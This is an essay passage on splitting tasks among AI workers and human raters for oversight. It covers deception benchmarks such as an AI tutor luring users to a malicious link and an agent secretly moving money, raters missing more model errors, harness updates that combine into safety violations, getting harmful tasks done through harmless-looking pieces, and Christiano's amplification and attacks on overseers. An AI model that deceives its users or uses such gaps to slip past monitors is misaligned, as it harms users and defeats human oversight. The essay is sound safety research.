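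Splitting suited the questions in FACTS Search because many of them are chains of facts. One question is about identifying a politician who joined a BBC council in the same year that two other events happened. People received almost half of the subtasks in this dataset and could look up each fact separately. Once all the facts are right, the answer follows from them, so the subtasks cover the whole question.

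The gain on QuALITY is harder to attribute to splitting. Xu and colleagues suggest that the subtasks directed attention to the relevant passages. But people received only 0.5% of the subtasks in this dataset, and the final score was the same as GPT-5-mini's score alone. The 25-point gain may only reflect that the model handles a long story better than an unaided layperson.

On GPQA Diamond, the one success was a chemistry problem that proceeds reagent by reagent. The eleven failures needed several kinds of expert knowledge at once, such as interpreting a spectrum while working out a molecule's symmetry. On some of them, GPT-5-mini answered every subtask with a confidence of 0.9 or more, sent none to a person, and still got the final answer wrong. The fall of 41.7 points probably overstates the damage slightly. The correct answer was always the first option in this dataset, and participants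 chose the first option 38% of the time here but only 21% elsewhere. This may have raised the score of the people who worked alone.

The worst results came from the three deception datasets, where the task was to read a conversation or a record of an AI assistant's work and judge whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. Xu and colleagues report in their appendix that all 17 answers were wrong after splitting, whereas people alone had got 9 right and GPT-5-mini alone had got 14. Their introduction gives the result as "+0pp", which suggests that splitting made no difference, but they later give it as 0%, which matches the appendix.

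In one Hidden Agenda conversation, an AI tutor gives gardening advice while trying to get the user to click on a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, ground-cover plants and keeping cats away. In a SHADE-Arena case, an agent secretly moves money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini produced fourteen subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered all of them with high confidence and sent none to a person. Neither set of subtasks included judging whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. The subtasks for a Web of Lies conversation came closer, because they included checking the false claim that the assistant was promoting. But the two that went to people were about sources and alternative motives, not directly about deception.

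In the terms of the working definition, these splits fail on completeness, and no amount of care in answering the subtasks could have repaired them. Imagine a second conversation, w′, in which an honest tutor gives the same gardening advice as the malicious tutor in the first, w. Let S₁ to Sₙ be the correct answers to the subtasks and Q the correct answer to the original question. Then

```
S₁(w) = S₁(w′), …, Sₙ(w) = Sₙ(w′),   but   Q(w) ≠ Q(w′)
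```

Any method that combines only the subtask answers must give both tutors the same verdict, so it will be wrong about one of them. Anyone can test a split before the work starts by looking for two situations that need different final answers but would give the same answers to every subtask.

Even so, a score of zero is surprising, because guessing would get about half of 17 yes-or-no questions right. A system that always answered "no" would have been right about the harmless conversations, which made up about a third of the full datasets. Either these 17 included no harmless conversations, or some of the final answers were neither yes nor no. Xu and colleagues' explanation is compatible with both, since a model that combines ten pieces of gardening advice may well produce more gardening advice.

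As a safeguard, the procedure sent uncertain subtasks to people, but these were only 4% of the subtasks for Hidden Agenda and 2.3% for SHADE-Arena. GPT-5-mini was confident in its answers because the gardening questions were easy, and nothing in the procedure measured whether they were the right questions to ask. Its confidence in its answers to the undivided questions would not have helped either, because on the 306 deception questions in the full collection, it was about equally high for right and wrong answers.

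The failure extends beyond deception. For some logic puzzles in BIG-Bench, GPT-5-mini translated each character's statement into formal logic with complete confidence, but it left solving the puzzle, the only difficult step, to the recomposition instead of making it a subtask.

Xu and colleagues suggest tailoring the splitting instructions to the type of question. For a deception task, each subtask could be to check whether part of the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. They would also require every split to include the step that determines the final answer. As an alternative to splitting, they propose showing people the whole conversation with the suspicious passages highlighted. All these results come from one small model, one way of splitting and non-expert raters, so they show that a split can lose the question entirely but not how often this would happen with better systems.

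### Restating the objective

Several of the same researchers followed part of this advice in the later study by Shi and colleagues. There, the model (Gemini 3 Flash) first states the overall objective and then explains how each subtask relates to it. It answers every subtask several times and uses the share of matching answers as its measure of confidence. The rater sees the confident answers already filled in, can change them, and answers the remaining subtasks. The model then either splits the unresolved parts further or drafts a final answer for the rater to review.

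The study covered 3,957 questions from eight datasets, with at least three raters per question in each condition. The raters' joint answer was right 62.5% of the time without assistance and 64.5% of the time with the subtasks. But on the questions that Gemini got wrong when it answered alone, the raters' accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%. Converted into approximate numbers for 1,000 questions, the published rates look like this:

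| | Gemini right (634 questions) | Gemini wrong (366 questions) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters right without assistance | 492 | 132 | 624 |
| Raters right with subtasks | 565 | 80 | 645 |

With the subtasks, raters agreed with the model more often when it was right and corrected it less often when it was wrong. The first effect was larger, so average accuracy rose, a small improvement for someone who only wants answers. But an overseer's job is to catch the model's errors, and by this count the raters caught 80 with the subtasks, down from 132 without assistance. An ideal combination that was right whenever either Gemini or the raters were right would answer 766 of the 1,000 questions correctly without assistance and about 714 with the subtasks.

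The same thing happened in SafeAgentBench, a safety task in which people decide whether a household robot should carry out a plan or refuse. The raters' accuracy on detailed unsafe plans fell from 89.7% without the subtasks to 84.9% with them, but it rose on safe plans.

In some datasets, raters had little left to decide. On CulturalBench, a test of knowledge about different cultures, the model had filled in 96% of the subtask answers, and in 86.5% of sessions the rater had nothing left to add. The subtasks could also lead raters towards the model's own opinion. In another comparison of two chatbot replies, a user was worried that writing for streaming audiences had changed the art. The first reply discussed the point and asked the user a question, while the second began by assuring the user that the concern was valid. One of Gemini's subtasks was to decide which reply gave "a more empathetic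 and detailed validation". Gemini chose the second, both for this subtask and overall. All three raters who saw this agreed, but the original participant and all three unassisted raters preferred the first. Every subtask was relevant to choosing a reply, but this one substituted validation for whatever the user had valued.

Splitting can also lose a condition that connects the parts. One FACTS question asked for a Danish film director born exactly 24 years after a certain kind of musician and 60 years after a film producer, and it named none of them. The answer depends on finding three people whose birth years fit together. Each of the three raters started from a different name and birth year that the model had filled in, and each reached a different wrong director. Gemini had found the right director when it answered the question as a whole.

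These comparisons are observational. Shi and colleagues collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records do not establish that they assigned people to the conditions at random, so the two groups may have differed in ability or effort. The "questions that Gemini got wrong" are those it got wrong when answering the whole question, and what it wrote in the subtasks could differ from those answers. In two datasets, the standalone model could search the web, unlike the model that prepared the subtasks.

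The 2-point gain is especially fragile. On CulturalBench, the program that read the raters' answers at first discarded 26% of the unassisted answers because of their format, but almost none of the assisted ones. This error accounted for most of the apparent advantage of splitting on that dataset until Shi and colleagues corrected it. The fall from 36.2% to 21.8% is much larger, but a randomized experiment is still needed to confirm that the subtasks caused it.

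The appendix shows no collapse on deception like the one in the earlier study. On SHADE-Arena, the one deception dataset that both studies used, accuracy was 61.0% without assistance and 71.7% with the subtasks, the same as Gemini alone. On Liar's Bench, where people judge whether an AI's final message is deceptive, accuracy was 46.9% without assistance and 48.0% with it, both slightly below the roughly 50% that guessing would give.

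Restating the objective may have brought the missing question back, but neither study shows how much this contributed to the improvement. The model and the interface had also changed, raters could now review the final answer, and the earlier study had tested only six SHADE-Arena cases, all chosen because GPT-5-mini was unsure of them.

### Keeping the request in view

Zheng and colleagues built OneDayAgent, a program that guides an AI agent through everyday jobs with many steps, such as researching a subject and preparing a presentation about it. The program divides a request into at most six subtasks and keeps the original request as the goal that every subtask must serve. Later subtasks receive the answers and files from earlier ones, but not the full record of how the agent produced them. If the context fills up, the program summarises the older steps but keeps the original request. At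 the end, a separate check compares the finished product with the request, and the agent adds whatever is missing.

Zheng and colleagues ran the program on 104 tasks with and without the splitting and the check. Another AI model scored the results from 0 to 1.

| Version | Score | Average minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| Neither splitting nor final check | 0.771 | 27.6 |
| Splitting only | 0.804 | 38.1 |
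| Final check only | 0.804 | 29.7 |
| Both | 0.821 | 53.6 |

Comparing the result with the request helped as much as splitting the task did, and took much less time. The agent also made repairs more often when it had split the task (8.6% compared with 3.9%). One would expect this if splitting loses requirements, but with 104 tasks the difference is only a handful of cases.

Every version that split a task also kept the original request in view, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping it there. A direct test would run the same agent on the same tasks and remove the request from the subtasks in half the runs. Keeping the request in view takes little effort, and it could plausibly have helped in the gardening case, where the request contained the question that the subtasks left out.

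Giving every worker the original request helps less when the request itself is incomplete. In the hospital case, every worker could have had the director's exact words, "cut the list by a third within a year", at the top of the page. The worker who removed patients for not answering a letter would have seen nothing in those words that ruled it out.

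## When acceptable parts make an unacceptable whole, and the reverse

The hospital's two surgical teams each had a plan that was harmless on its own, but together the plans left no beds for emergencies. A plan can also be right as a whole even though one of its steps would be wrong without the others, as when someone deletes an old backup to make room for a new one.

### Two safe parts that are unsafe together

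Spera (2026) proves in *Safety is Non-Compositional* that two sets of capabilities can each be safe while their combination is not. In the proof, a *capability* is something a system can do or has available, such as searching for flights or reading a customer's profile. A *rule* makes a new capability available only when the system has all the capabilities the rule requires. In Spera's example of an AI that books a trip to Paris, the AI can book the flight only after it has both worked out the best price and checked the visa requirements.

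The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is everything that the rules make reachable from A. We compute it by starting with A, applying every rule whose preconditions are all present, adding the results, and repeating until nothing new appears. A is safe if cl(A) contains no forbidden capabilities.

Now take a system with three capabilities and one rule:

```
capabilities:   u₁, u₂, f          forbidden: f
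only rule:      u₁ and u₂ together make f available

cl({u₁})      =  {u₁}              safe
cl({u₂})      =  {u₂}              safe
cl({u₁, u₂})  =  {u₁, u₂, f}       unsafe
```

A worker with only u₁ or only u₂ lacks one of the rule's two preconditions, so the rule never applies and the worker cannot reach f. Together, the two workers have both preconditions, so the rule applies and they can reach f.

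Suppose one worker at a research institute has a list of patients' names and record numbers, and another has a list of record numbers and diagnoses. Neither can tell what condition any named patient has, but anyone with both lists can.

The failure can occur only if some rule has at least two preconditions. If every rule had only one, we could trace any forbidden capability back through a chain of rules to a single starting capability, and whoever held that starting capability would already have been unsafe alone.

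Spera concedes that the mathematics is old and claims only its application to AI agents as new. Logicians described the same behaviour in rules of this kind in the 1970s, and security researchers have studied for decades how harmless permissions add up to a dangerous one. Spera works for Minerva CQ, a Californian company, and has a provisional patent on the paper's methods. This gives Spera a commercial interest in the problem, but anyone can check the three-element proof by hand.

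The theorem also implies that someone could get a harmful task done through requests that each look harmless, so judging requests one by one is not enough.

An existence proof doesn't establish how often such failures occur. Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public collections and found that 383 (42.6%) contained at least one step with joint preconditions. The share was 47.4% in the first collection and 36.5% in the second. An automatic rule identified the dependencies in the first, and Spera acknowledges that it may overcount or undercount them. More importantly, a joint dependency can be harmless, as when booking a flight depends on both a price and a visa check. The figure shows that the structure behind the theorem is common in ordinary tool use, but not how often it makes available something that somebody would want to forbid.

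### Updates that passed their tests separately

A later study, *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), looked for actual failures in AI agents that improve themselves by updating their *harness*. The harness is the software and stored text around the language model, including the agent's memory, standing instructions, reusable procedures and tools. Developers often test each update before accepting it.

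Zhang and colleagues illustrate the danger with two updates to a banking agent. One adds Bob to a group of authorised people, and the other adds an account to those that the group may use. The first update alone gives Bob no account to use, and the second alone leaves him outside the group, but together they let him into the account.

To find such cases, they ran each request with neither update, with the first alone, with the second alone, and with both. They kept a case only if the agent was safe without the updates and both safe and useful with either one alone. They counted a failure if the agent broke a safety rule with both updates and they could trace the violation to the combination in the record of its actions. Nobody attacked the agent or planted a bad update. The updates came from existing methods for learning from experience, and all runs used Qwen3-32B, an open model.

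They also tested sets of three updates, in eight versions each. For these sets, they counted a failure only if the agent behaved acceptably with each update alone and with every pair, but broke a rule with all three.

| Test environment | Eligible pairs | Failures | Eligible triples | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo (banking) | 157 | 22 (14.0%) | 138 | 15 (10.9%) |
| Agent-SafetyBench | 11 | 2 (18.2%) | too few | – |
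| Agent Security Bench | 1,243 | 19 (1.5%) | 578 | 3 (0.5%) |

The 18 failures among triples are the more worrying result for an overseer, because a developer who had tested every pair would have missed them all.

The percentages themselves mean little. All the AgentDojo requests were variants of one refund calculation, and the updates came from a pool of eleven, so the 22 failures there may be a few failures seen many times. In Agent Security Bench, the tool update always gave the agent access to something consequential, such as a control for shutting down systems. Language models also vary from one run to the next, so some violations may have appeared in the joint version by chance, although inspecting the agent's actions should have removed many of these. Zhang and colleagues say they did not aim to estimate how common such failures are in deployed systems, but they did show that the failures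 happen with ordinary updates that had passed separate tests.

### What it costs to check the whole

Besides checking each part, a developer can check the whole system or restrict how its parts combine, either with fixed rules or by training the coordinator to combine results only in approved ways.

If someone has written down all the rules, the developer can check the whole quickly by pooling the capabilities of all the workers and computing the closure of the pool once. The time this computation takes grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. If the pool is safe, every way of dividing it among workers is safe too, since taking capabilities away can't make anything new reachable.

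The capabilities a task needs are often unsafe in combination, as when a hospital needs both names and diagnoses. The developer then has to keep certain capabilities apart, but giving them to different workers may not be enough, because the workers' results are normally recombined. If both lists go to the same coordinator, it can match names to diagnoses, which neither worker could do alone.

A developer who expects many different teams of agents might want a list of all the dangerous combinations. Spera defines a minimal unsafe set as an unsafe set of capabilities that becomes safe if any one of them is removed. A team is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include such a set. But the list can be enormous. Suppose a forbidden result requires all of 20 steps, and each step can be achieved in two ways. Every choice of one way per step gives a different minimal unsafe set, so there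 are at least 2²⁰, or more than a million.

Spera also wrongly states that deciding whether a given set belongs on the list is "coNP-complete", which would mean that nobody knows a fast method. Testing a set of ten capabilities takes only eleven quick closure calculations, one for the full set and one for each of the ten sets that leave out one capability. The difficulty comes from the length of the list. The paper also presents a theorem that each added capability brings diminishing returns, but the three-element example contradicts it, since adding u₂ to nothing gains one capability and adding it to u₁ gains two. An overseer who has watched nine harmless additions therefore has no guarantee that the tenth will be harmless.

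All of this assumes that the rules are known. Spera's model would flag the two surgical teams if somebody had entered the rule "both plans together fill the ward". Assume-guarantee contracts have the same limit. Where nobody knows the rules, developers have to find dangerous combinations by testing, and the number of tests grows quickly. With three kinds of component and n items of each kind, Zhang and colleagues count

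```
3n² + n³
```

combinations that take at most one item of each kind and at least two kinds. For ten items of each kind that is 1,300 combinations, and for a hundred it is 1,030,000. At that size, each new item adds another 10,200. If two memories could also interact with each other, the count would be far higher, since even 30 items form more than a billion different subsets.

Zhang and colleagues compared four ways of catching the 43 failures among pairs:

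| Method | Failures that remained, of 43 | Extra seconds per task |
|---|---|---|
| Test the whole agent again after each update | 12 | 77.1–137.8 |
| Test only the updates that seem to affect behaviour | 14 | 17.4–33.8 |
| Check every action while the agent works | 1 | 80.5–139.5 |
| Check an action only when it involves a suspected interaction | 3 | 19.8–32.5 |

Even testing the whole agent in advance missed more than a quarter of the failures. Two updates can have no effect on each other until a particular request involves both, and the test may not include such a request. Checking during the work avoids this problem because it covers the combinations that actually occur. The paper's own method, last in the table, keeps a list of interactions that have occurred or seem plausible, and it ran the check on 20% to 34% of the agent's actions.

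These results probably overstate how well the two methods that check actions work. The monitor judged whether an action was safe by the same criteria that the benchmarks used to score the agent. Those criteria aren't available outside a benchmark, so a monitor that checks at the right moment may still fail to recognise the harm.

### Professor Procrastinate

Moral philosophers have a standard example for a whole that is right while a part of it may be wrong. Holly Smith published the original version in 1978, and the best-known discussion is a 1986 paper by Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter. In the version given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a student asks Professor Procrastinate to comment on a paper before a job talk. There are three possible outcomes:

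```
best:     she agrees and reviews the paper       first-rate job offer
middle:   she declines, someone else reviews it  second-rate job offer
worst:    she agrees and doesn't review it       no job offer
```

The professor is able to do the review. But if she agrees, she will put it off and never write it. Should she agree?

*Actualists* say no. They think whether an act is right depends on what would actually happen if the agent did it, and if she agrees, the student gets no job. *Possibilists* say yes. They think an act is right if it belongs to the best series of acts the agent can perform over her life. The best series here is agreeing and then reviewing, so she ought to agree despite her laziness.

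The most common objection to possibilism is that a person who follows it may cause the worst outcome. The professor agrees to do the review, as possibilism says she should, then doesn't do it, and the student ends up with nothing. Possibilists answer that she has an unconditional obligation to agree and do the review, and a conditional obligation to decline given that she won't do it.

Another objection is that a friend who knows the professor well would surely tell her to decline, which suggests that declining is right. The philosopher Fred Feldman replied that good advice need not be true. If a child always does the opposite of what we say, and lives depend on the child's turning right, we should tell the child to turn left, though the child ought to turn right. Likewise, the friend ought to say whatever leads to the best result, even if the professor ought to do something else.

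Possibilism can also be too lenient. Apathetic Andy could give to charity tomorrow whether he plays video games or reads a book on ethics tonight, but he will give nothing unless he reads the book. Because possibilism is based only on what he could do, and both plans are equally good, it permits the games and doesn't require the reading that would make him reliable.

Critics object that actualism lets people escape their duties by being unreliable. Procrastinate may decline to help the student because she knows she would let the student down, while a conscientious professor would have to help. The objection is stronger when the stakes are higher. If a murderer could kill nobody, but will in fact kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, actualism implies that he should kill the one.

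Actualism also seems to imply contradictory obligations. The professor ought to agree and write the review, because that is better than declining. But she also ought to decline, because if she agreed, she wouldn't write the review, and that would be worse than declining. She can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter, quoted in the Philosophy, et cetera blog post *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009), reply that she can still do everything she ought to do. If she did agree and write the review, it would no longer be true that she wouldn't write it, so the reason for declining would disappear.

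Their answer has a price. It requires them to reject a principle that most people take for granted, where O means "ought":

```
O(A and B)  →  O(A) and O(B)
```

Jackson and Pargetter accept that the professor ought to agree to write the review and then write it, but deny that she ought to agree. They therefore reject the principle that if someone ought to do A and B, then she ought to do A and she ought to do B. Anyone who splits a task relies on something like this principle, because they naturally assume that if the whole plan is right, each worker is right to do their part.

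*Securitists* take a position in between, based on what the agent can ensure by deciding now. Cohen and Timmerman, in *Probabilism*, explain that a series of acts is *securable* for someone if she can form an intention now that would lead her to carry it out. If firmly resolving today to write the review would lead the professor to write it, she ought to agree. If she would fail whatever she resolved today, she has to treat her later failure as a fact, like another person's behaviour, and decline. Critics object that this still excuses people whose bad character keeps them from securing the best series.

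In *Moral Obligations*, Timmerman and Cohen (2016) propose that there are two moral "oughts" and that each side is right about one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, there is no consensus on which view is most plausible.

The two theories disagree only when the same agent is responsible for both steps, so people who split tasks among separate workers can avoid much of this dispute. Under possibilism, an agent should do its part in the best series of acts that *it* can perform. If one worker's job is to agree and another's is to write the review, the first worker cannot write the review. Even a possibilist then has to take the second worker's failure as given, and would tell the first worker to decline. The person who hands out the instructions is in the position of the professor's friend, and here too both sides recommend whatever leads to the best result.

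### When one part falls short of the plan

The professor's choice is all or nothing, but usually a part goes only somewhat worse than planned, and someone must decide whether the other workers should carry on as before. Lipsey and Lancaster studied this problem in economics in *The General Theory of Second Best* (1956, reprinted 1973). Their theorem is that if one of the conditions for an ideal result cannot be met, meeting the others, even if still possible, is in general no longer best.

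Wiens (2019), in *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think*, points out that nothing in the mathematics is specific to economics. The model has n quantities, a function F that says how valuable each combination of them is, and a constraint G that limits which combinations are possible. The ideal combination satisfies

```
Fᵢ / Fₙ  =  Gᵢ / Gₙ      for each i from 1 to n − 1
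```

Here Fᵢ is the value gained from a little more of quantity i, and Gᵢ is how much of the limited resource that increase uses up. The equation means that the rate at which two quantities can replace each other without loss of value equals the rate at which the constraint allows us to exchange them. If these rates differed, we could gain by shifting a little from one quantity to the other. The theorem concerns what happens when one of these equations can't hold.

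Suppose a team has twelve hours to divide among research, checking and writing for a report, and the report's quality is the product of the three numbers of hours. A report without any checking is then worthless, however well the team writes it, and the ideal plan gives each task four hours. Now suppose the writing always takes twice as long as the research. Should checking still get as much time as writing, as in the ideal plan?

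| Division of the twelve hours | Research | Checking | Writing | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal, no longer possible | 4 | 4 | 4 | 64 |
| Checking still equals writing | 2.4 | 4.8 | 4.8 | 55.3 |
| Checking still equals research | 3 | 3 | 6 | 54 |
| Best still possible | 2.67 | 4 | 5.33 | 56.9 |

Keeping either of the remaining ideal ratios gives a worse report than abandoning both. A checker who insisted on spending as much time as the writer would make the report worse, even though that was the right standard in the original plan.

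Wiens notes, however, that the other conditions still apply in special cases, roughly when the parts don't affect one another's value. Schwarz, in *On Lipsey and Lancaster and Wiens on the theory of second best*, adds that the theorem is about ratios between quantities that trade off against each other, and doesn't show that the best available result is far from the ideal. In the example, checking gets four hours in both the ideal plan and the best remaining one.

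The theorem does mean that a worker can't tell from the subtask alone what to aim for. *A Critique of Ng's Third-Best Theory* makes this point about markets. Satisfying the ideal condition in one market doesn't always increase welfare, so a policymaker also has to know how that market relates to the others. The same may be true when people divide up an inquiry, since *What Second-Best Epistemology Could Be* argues that the division of intellectual labour can have second-best problems too.

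### Replacing a backup

Suppose a company has a single backup of its customer database. The backup is a week old, and the company wants to replace it with a new one. A coordinating agent tells one worker to delete the old backup and another to write the new one. Four results are possible:

| | New backup written | New backup not written |
|---|---|---|
| **Old backup deleted** | One up-to-date copy and free space | No copy |
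| **Old backup kept** | Two copies and less space | One copy, a week old |

The plan is meant to produce the top-left result, and deleting the old backup is a proper part of it. If the new backup isn't written, the same deletion leaves the company with no backup. An overseer who looks only at the deletion can't tell whether it is acceptable, because that depends on what the other worker does.

Carrying out only one of the two steps is closer to the plan than carrying out neither, but it is worse if that step is the deletion. This resembles the theory of second best, although that theorem is about quantities that change gradually, and a file is either there or not. Backup retention is a closer match. If one worker makes a new backup of the company's files every night, it may be plenty for another worker to keep each backup for three days. But if a slow network reduces the backups to one a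 week, deleting them after three days will leave the company without a copy for more than half of each week.

If there is enough space for both copies, the company can avoid the danger by ordering the steps carefully. The first worker writes the new backup, somebody tests it by restoring the database from it, and the second worker deletes the old one only after that test succeeds. If the work stops after any step, the company still has at least one usable copy. In general, a sequence is safe to interrupt if the situation is acceptable after each step, so a step that would be harmful on its own should come after the steps that make it harmless.

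A fixed order also makes checking easier. Ten steps that can each happen or not, independently, can leave 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different situations. If the steps run one after another and everything halts when one fails, there are eleven. The work takes longer, because the workers can no longer work at the same time. Procrastinate could apply the same remedy by writing the review before agreeing to do it.

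Sometimes the order can't be changed. If the disk has no room for a second copy, the new backup has to wait for the deletion. And if the deletion has to wait for the new backup, both workers will wait for ever, like the two dinner guests who each promised to come if the other did. The coordinator can then ask whether the risk of deleting first is worth taking. Let p be the probability that the writing fails. Deleting first is better than keeping the old backup if

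```
(1 − p) × value of the new copy  +  p × value of no copy   >   value of the old copy
```

Suppose the new copy is worth 100, the week-old copy 90, and no copy 0. Deleting first is better only if p, the chance that the worker fails to write the new copy, is below 10%. An actualist coordinator would estimate p from how often this worker has failed before. A coordinator that checked only whether the worker *could* write the backup would ignore p and delete the old copy even if the worker usually failed.

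Being able to undo the deletion changes the calculation a great deal. Suppose the worker moves the old backup to cheap storage elsewhere for a month instead of deleting it, and that fetching it back costs 5. A failed write now leaves the company with something worth 85 instead of 0, and the move is worthwhile as long as p is below about 67%. This works only if somebody notices the failure within the month. Some companies also treat "we always have a working copy" as a constraint. They can't offset the risk against the benefit of a fresher copy, so they can't accept any probability of failure above zero and have to find more storage before they delete anything.

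The coordinator also has to word the permission properly. Permission for the whole plan doesn't carry over to each step by itself:

```
permitted(write, test, then delete)   does not imply   permitted(delete)

permitted(delete)   if   a new backup exists and a test restore from it has succeeded
```

The condition for deleting the old backup has to be true when the deletion happens. "Delete the old backup, since a new one is being written" relies on a prediction about someone else's work. If the instruction is instead "Delete the old backup once the new one has passed a test restore", the worker can verify the condition, and a program can enforce it by blocking the deletion until then. The coordinator also has to include the condition when it assigns the subtask. If it shortens the instruction to "delete the old backup", the worker has no way of knowing that the permission was conditional.

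Another way to protect the old copy is to give both steps to one worker as a single operation. The blog Philosophy, et cetera (2009) distinguishes a complex act, which someone can decide on now and thereby bring about, from a mere sequence, whose later part depends on decisions the person doesn't yet control. Database transactions are similar to complex acts in that either every change takes effect or none does. But putting two steps in one instruction doesn't create such an operation. A worker told to "delete the old backup and write a new one" can still crash after the deletion and leave the company with no copy, as could happen with two workers.

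The possibilists' complaint about unreliable people also applies here. If the new backup fails every night, the condition on deletion keeps the old copy safe, and nobody breaks a rule. But after a month, the company's only backup is five weeks old. The condition prevented the worst outcome, but the company still doesn't have the backup it asked for. Failed writes therefore have to be reported to someone who can repair them.

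## Whether a group of well-meaning helpers stays well-meaning

Amplification, in which a person splits a question among copies of an AI assistant, is safe only if a group of trustworthy members is also trustworthy as a whole. This doesn't follow logically, since two workers can each be safe alone but unsafe together. In 2017, Paul Christiano, one of the originators of amplification, made a case for trusting the group.

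### The argument by induction

Christiano calls an agent *benign* if it isn't acting against its principal's interests. The word is informal, and an incompetent agent can be benign. His argument has three premises:

1. The person who oversees the first round is benign.
2. Training an AI under a benign overseer produces a benign AI.
3. A benign person who consults many copies of a benign AI forms a benign group.

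Call the person H and the successive AIs A₁, A₂ and so on. The premises then form a chain:

```
H                           is benign    (premise 1)
A₁, trained by H            is benign    (premise 2)
H with many copies of A₁    is benign    (premise 3)
A₂, trained by that group   is benign    (premise 2)
H with many copies of A₂    is benign    (premise 3)
…
```

The chain can continue indefinitely, so if the premises are true, every later system is benign, however capable it becomes. Each group is slow because, in Christiano's scenario, H thinks for an hour and consults the assistant thousands of times. The AI trained by the group is fast but can do only some of what the group can do.

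Premise 2 requires a way to turn the overseer's judgement into a training signal. It also requires *robustness*, meaning that the AI stays benign in situations unlike those it met in training, even if it performs badly in them. Christiano thought robustness was the largest technical uncertainty in the plan. In a version of the plan that uses fewer resources, a single AI advises its own overseer during training, and it could influence the overseer's ratings so that they reward further manipulation. To prevent this, H would sometimes have to judge without the AI's help or consult an older version of it.

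Christiano said the argument was not yet formalised, and he did not know whether it could be formalised completely. He also warned that an agent may be benign only with high probability, and that the probability of error may grow exponentially from round to round. In that case premise 3 is too weak, because the group would have to be more reliable than its members. He still gave the basic strategy perhaps a 50% chance of eventually producing benign AI that performed as well as the best systems trained by trial and error.

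### Making an overseer harder to fool

Premise 1 is doubtful too, because anyone can be tricked, threatened or confused into a bad decision. An AI that learns from H's decisions will inherit these weaknesses.

Some failures happen by chance. If H had a destructive urge on one day in a million, several copies of H working together might reduce this to one day in a billion, since two copies would rarely have the urge at the same time. But a clever argument that persuades H to sabotage the work will also persuade ten copies of H. Such an argument is an *attack*, which means any input that makes an agent stop cooperating. Christiano's remedy for attacks is *security amplification*, which means combining agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members.

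He proposes to break complicated inputs into pieces too simple to contain an attack. Suppose we measure complexity in bits, the simplest attack on H has 40 bits, and each piece of a split question is always at least 5 bits simpler than the whole. A question of 43 bits then reaches the members in pieces of at most 38 bits, all of them safe. An attacker needs a question of at least 45 bits to get a harmful piece through. If a newly trained AI is as hard to attack as this group, a group of its copies raises the minimum to 50 bits, and so on until nobody can find an attack.

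Christiano lists five things that somebody must do to make this work:

1. Define a procedure for breaking questions down.
2. Define a suitable measure of complexity.
3. Show that every question above some basic level of complexity splits into strictly simpler ones.
4. Show that all questions below that level are safe.
5. Show that the group behaves well as long as each member does.

His procedure for the first is *meta-execution*, in which no agent takes in the whole input. The system stores everything as short messages, which can contain pointers to other messages or to agents. At each step an agent sees only a few messages and decides whether to open a pointer, start another agent, send a message or give its answer.

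For example, an assistant might misbehave whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". Under meta-execution, one copy of the assistant reads "not", another "playing" and a third "solitaire", and each answers questions about its own word. Other copies work out that the phrase denies something, and that the thing denied is an activity. The system can understand the phrase even though no copy has read all of it. An attacker would have to get the copies to produce the phrase themselves, and the copies can make this harder by choosing their wording partly at random.

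A misleading argument is harder to handle, because somebody eventually has to judge whether the conclusion follows. Christiano hoped that agents could assess the steps abstractly, but he allowed that a wrong argument might remain convincing however abstractly they examined it. He also accepted that the method would lose some abilities, such as translating a sentence by ear.

For the measure of complexity, he imagines a person making up questions at random. Half the time, the person first thinks of a random question and then picks one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If this process produces a question Q with probability μ(Q), its complexity is

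```
k(Q) = −log₂ μ(Q)
```

A rarer question is therefore more complex. Christiano was sure that this wasn't the right definition, but it shows how the third requirement could be met. The subquestion "When did this event happen?" can arise whether someone asks if the event helped to cause the Great Depression or if it resulted from the Spanish flu. Let Q′ be the subquestion, Q₁, Q₂ and so on the questions that lead to it, and N the number of subquestions per question. Then

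```
μ(Q′)  ≥  ( μ(Q₁) + μ(Q₂) + … ) / 2N
```

With sixteen subquestions per question, 2N is 32. If each original question contributes less than 1/32 of the sum, Q′ is more probable than any of them, and therefore simpler. This condition means that a worker who sees only the subquestion must have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing the original question, so the split has to discard about five bits of information about it.

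Showing every worker the original request helps to preserve the principal's intent, but it also exposes the workers to anything harmful in the request. Christiano's scheme protects the workers by withholding the original request from them, so it depends even more on whoever splits the question.

The fourth requirement is partly testable. A person who tries a new question every 30 seconds can test about 200,000 in a working year, and ten people can test two million. Christiano thought that if they concentrated on suspicious questions, they could do the equivalent of testing 100 million (10⁸) random ones. He felt fairly safe assuming that this many random questions would contain no attack, and unsafe assuming it for 10³⁰. On his measure these numbers correspond to about 27 and 100 bits, and he didn't know where in between the attacks begin.

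Christiano later added a note to his proposal saying that meta-execution clearly cannot work on its own, though he still found the basic approach to security plausible. The first requirement therefore remains unmet. The fifth requirement is the same as premise 3, which he called an important open question.

### Honest people who pass on the wrong message

A sceptic objected that these proposals amount to building a bureaucracy out of well-behaved agents, and that the bureaucracy itself might not behave well. Christiano himself had identified two ways this could happen.

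One risk is that H assembles a dangerous system by accident. Suppose H asks one helper what the user wants and another what would best achieve it. Each question is harmless by itself, but a system that acts on the second answer is pursuing its own estimate of the user's wishes, and it may carry on when the user objects. Christiano concluded that good sense would not be enough to prevent this, and that H would have to understand which combinations to avoid.

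The other way is for ideas to spread through the group because people find them persuasive. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes how this could happen in a large tree of helpers, each of whom can pass subquestions down to others. Somewhere near the bottom, a helper ignores the assigned question and replies with an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is compelling, the helper above passes it on, and so does the next. A big enough tree produces many such messages, and people at every level choose which to send further up. The message that finally reaches the top may be extremely persuasive and still wrong, even though everyone was trying to help.

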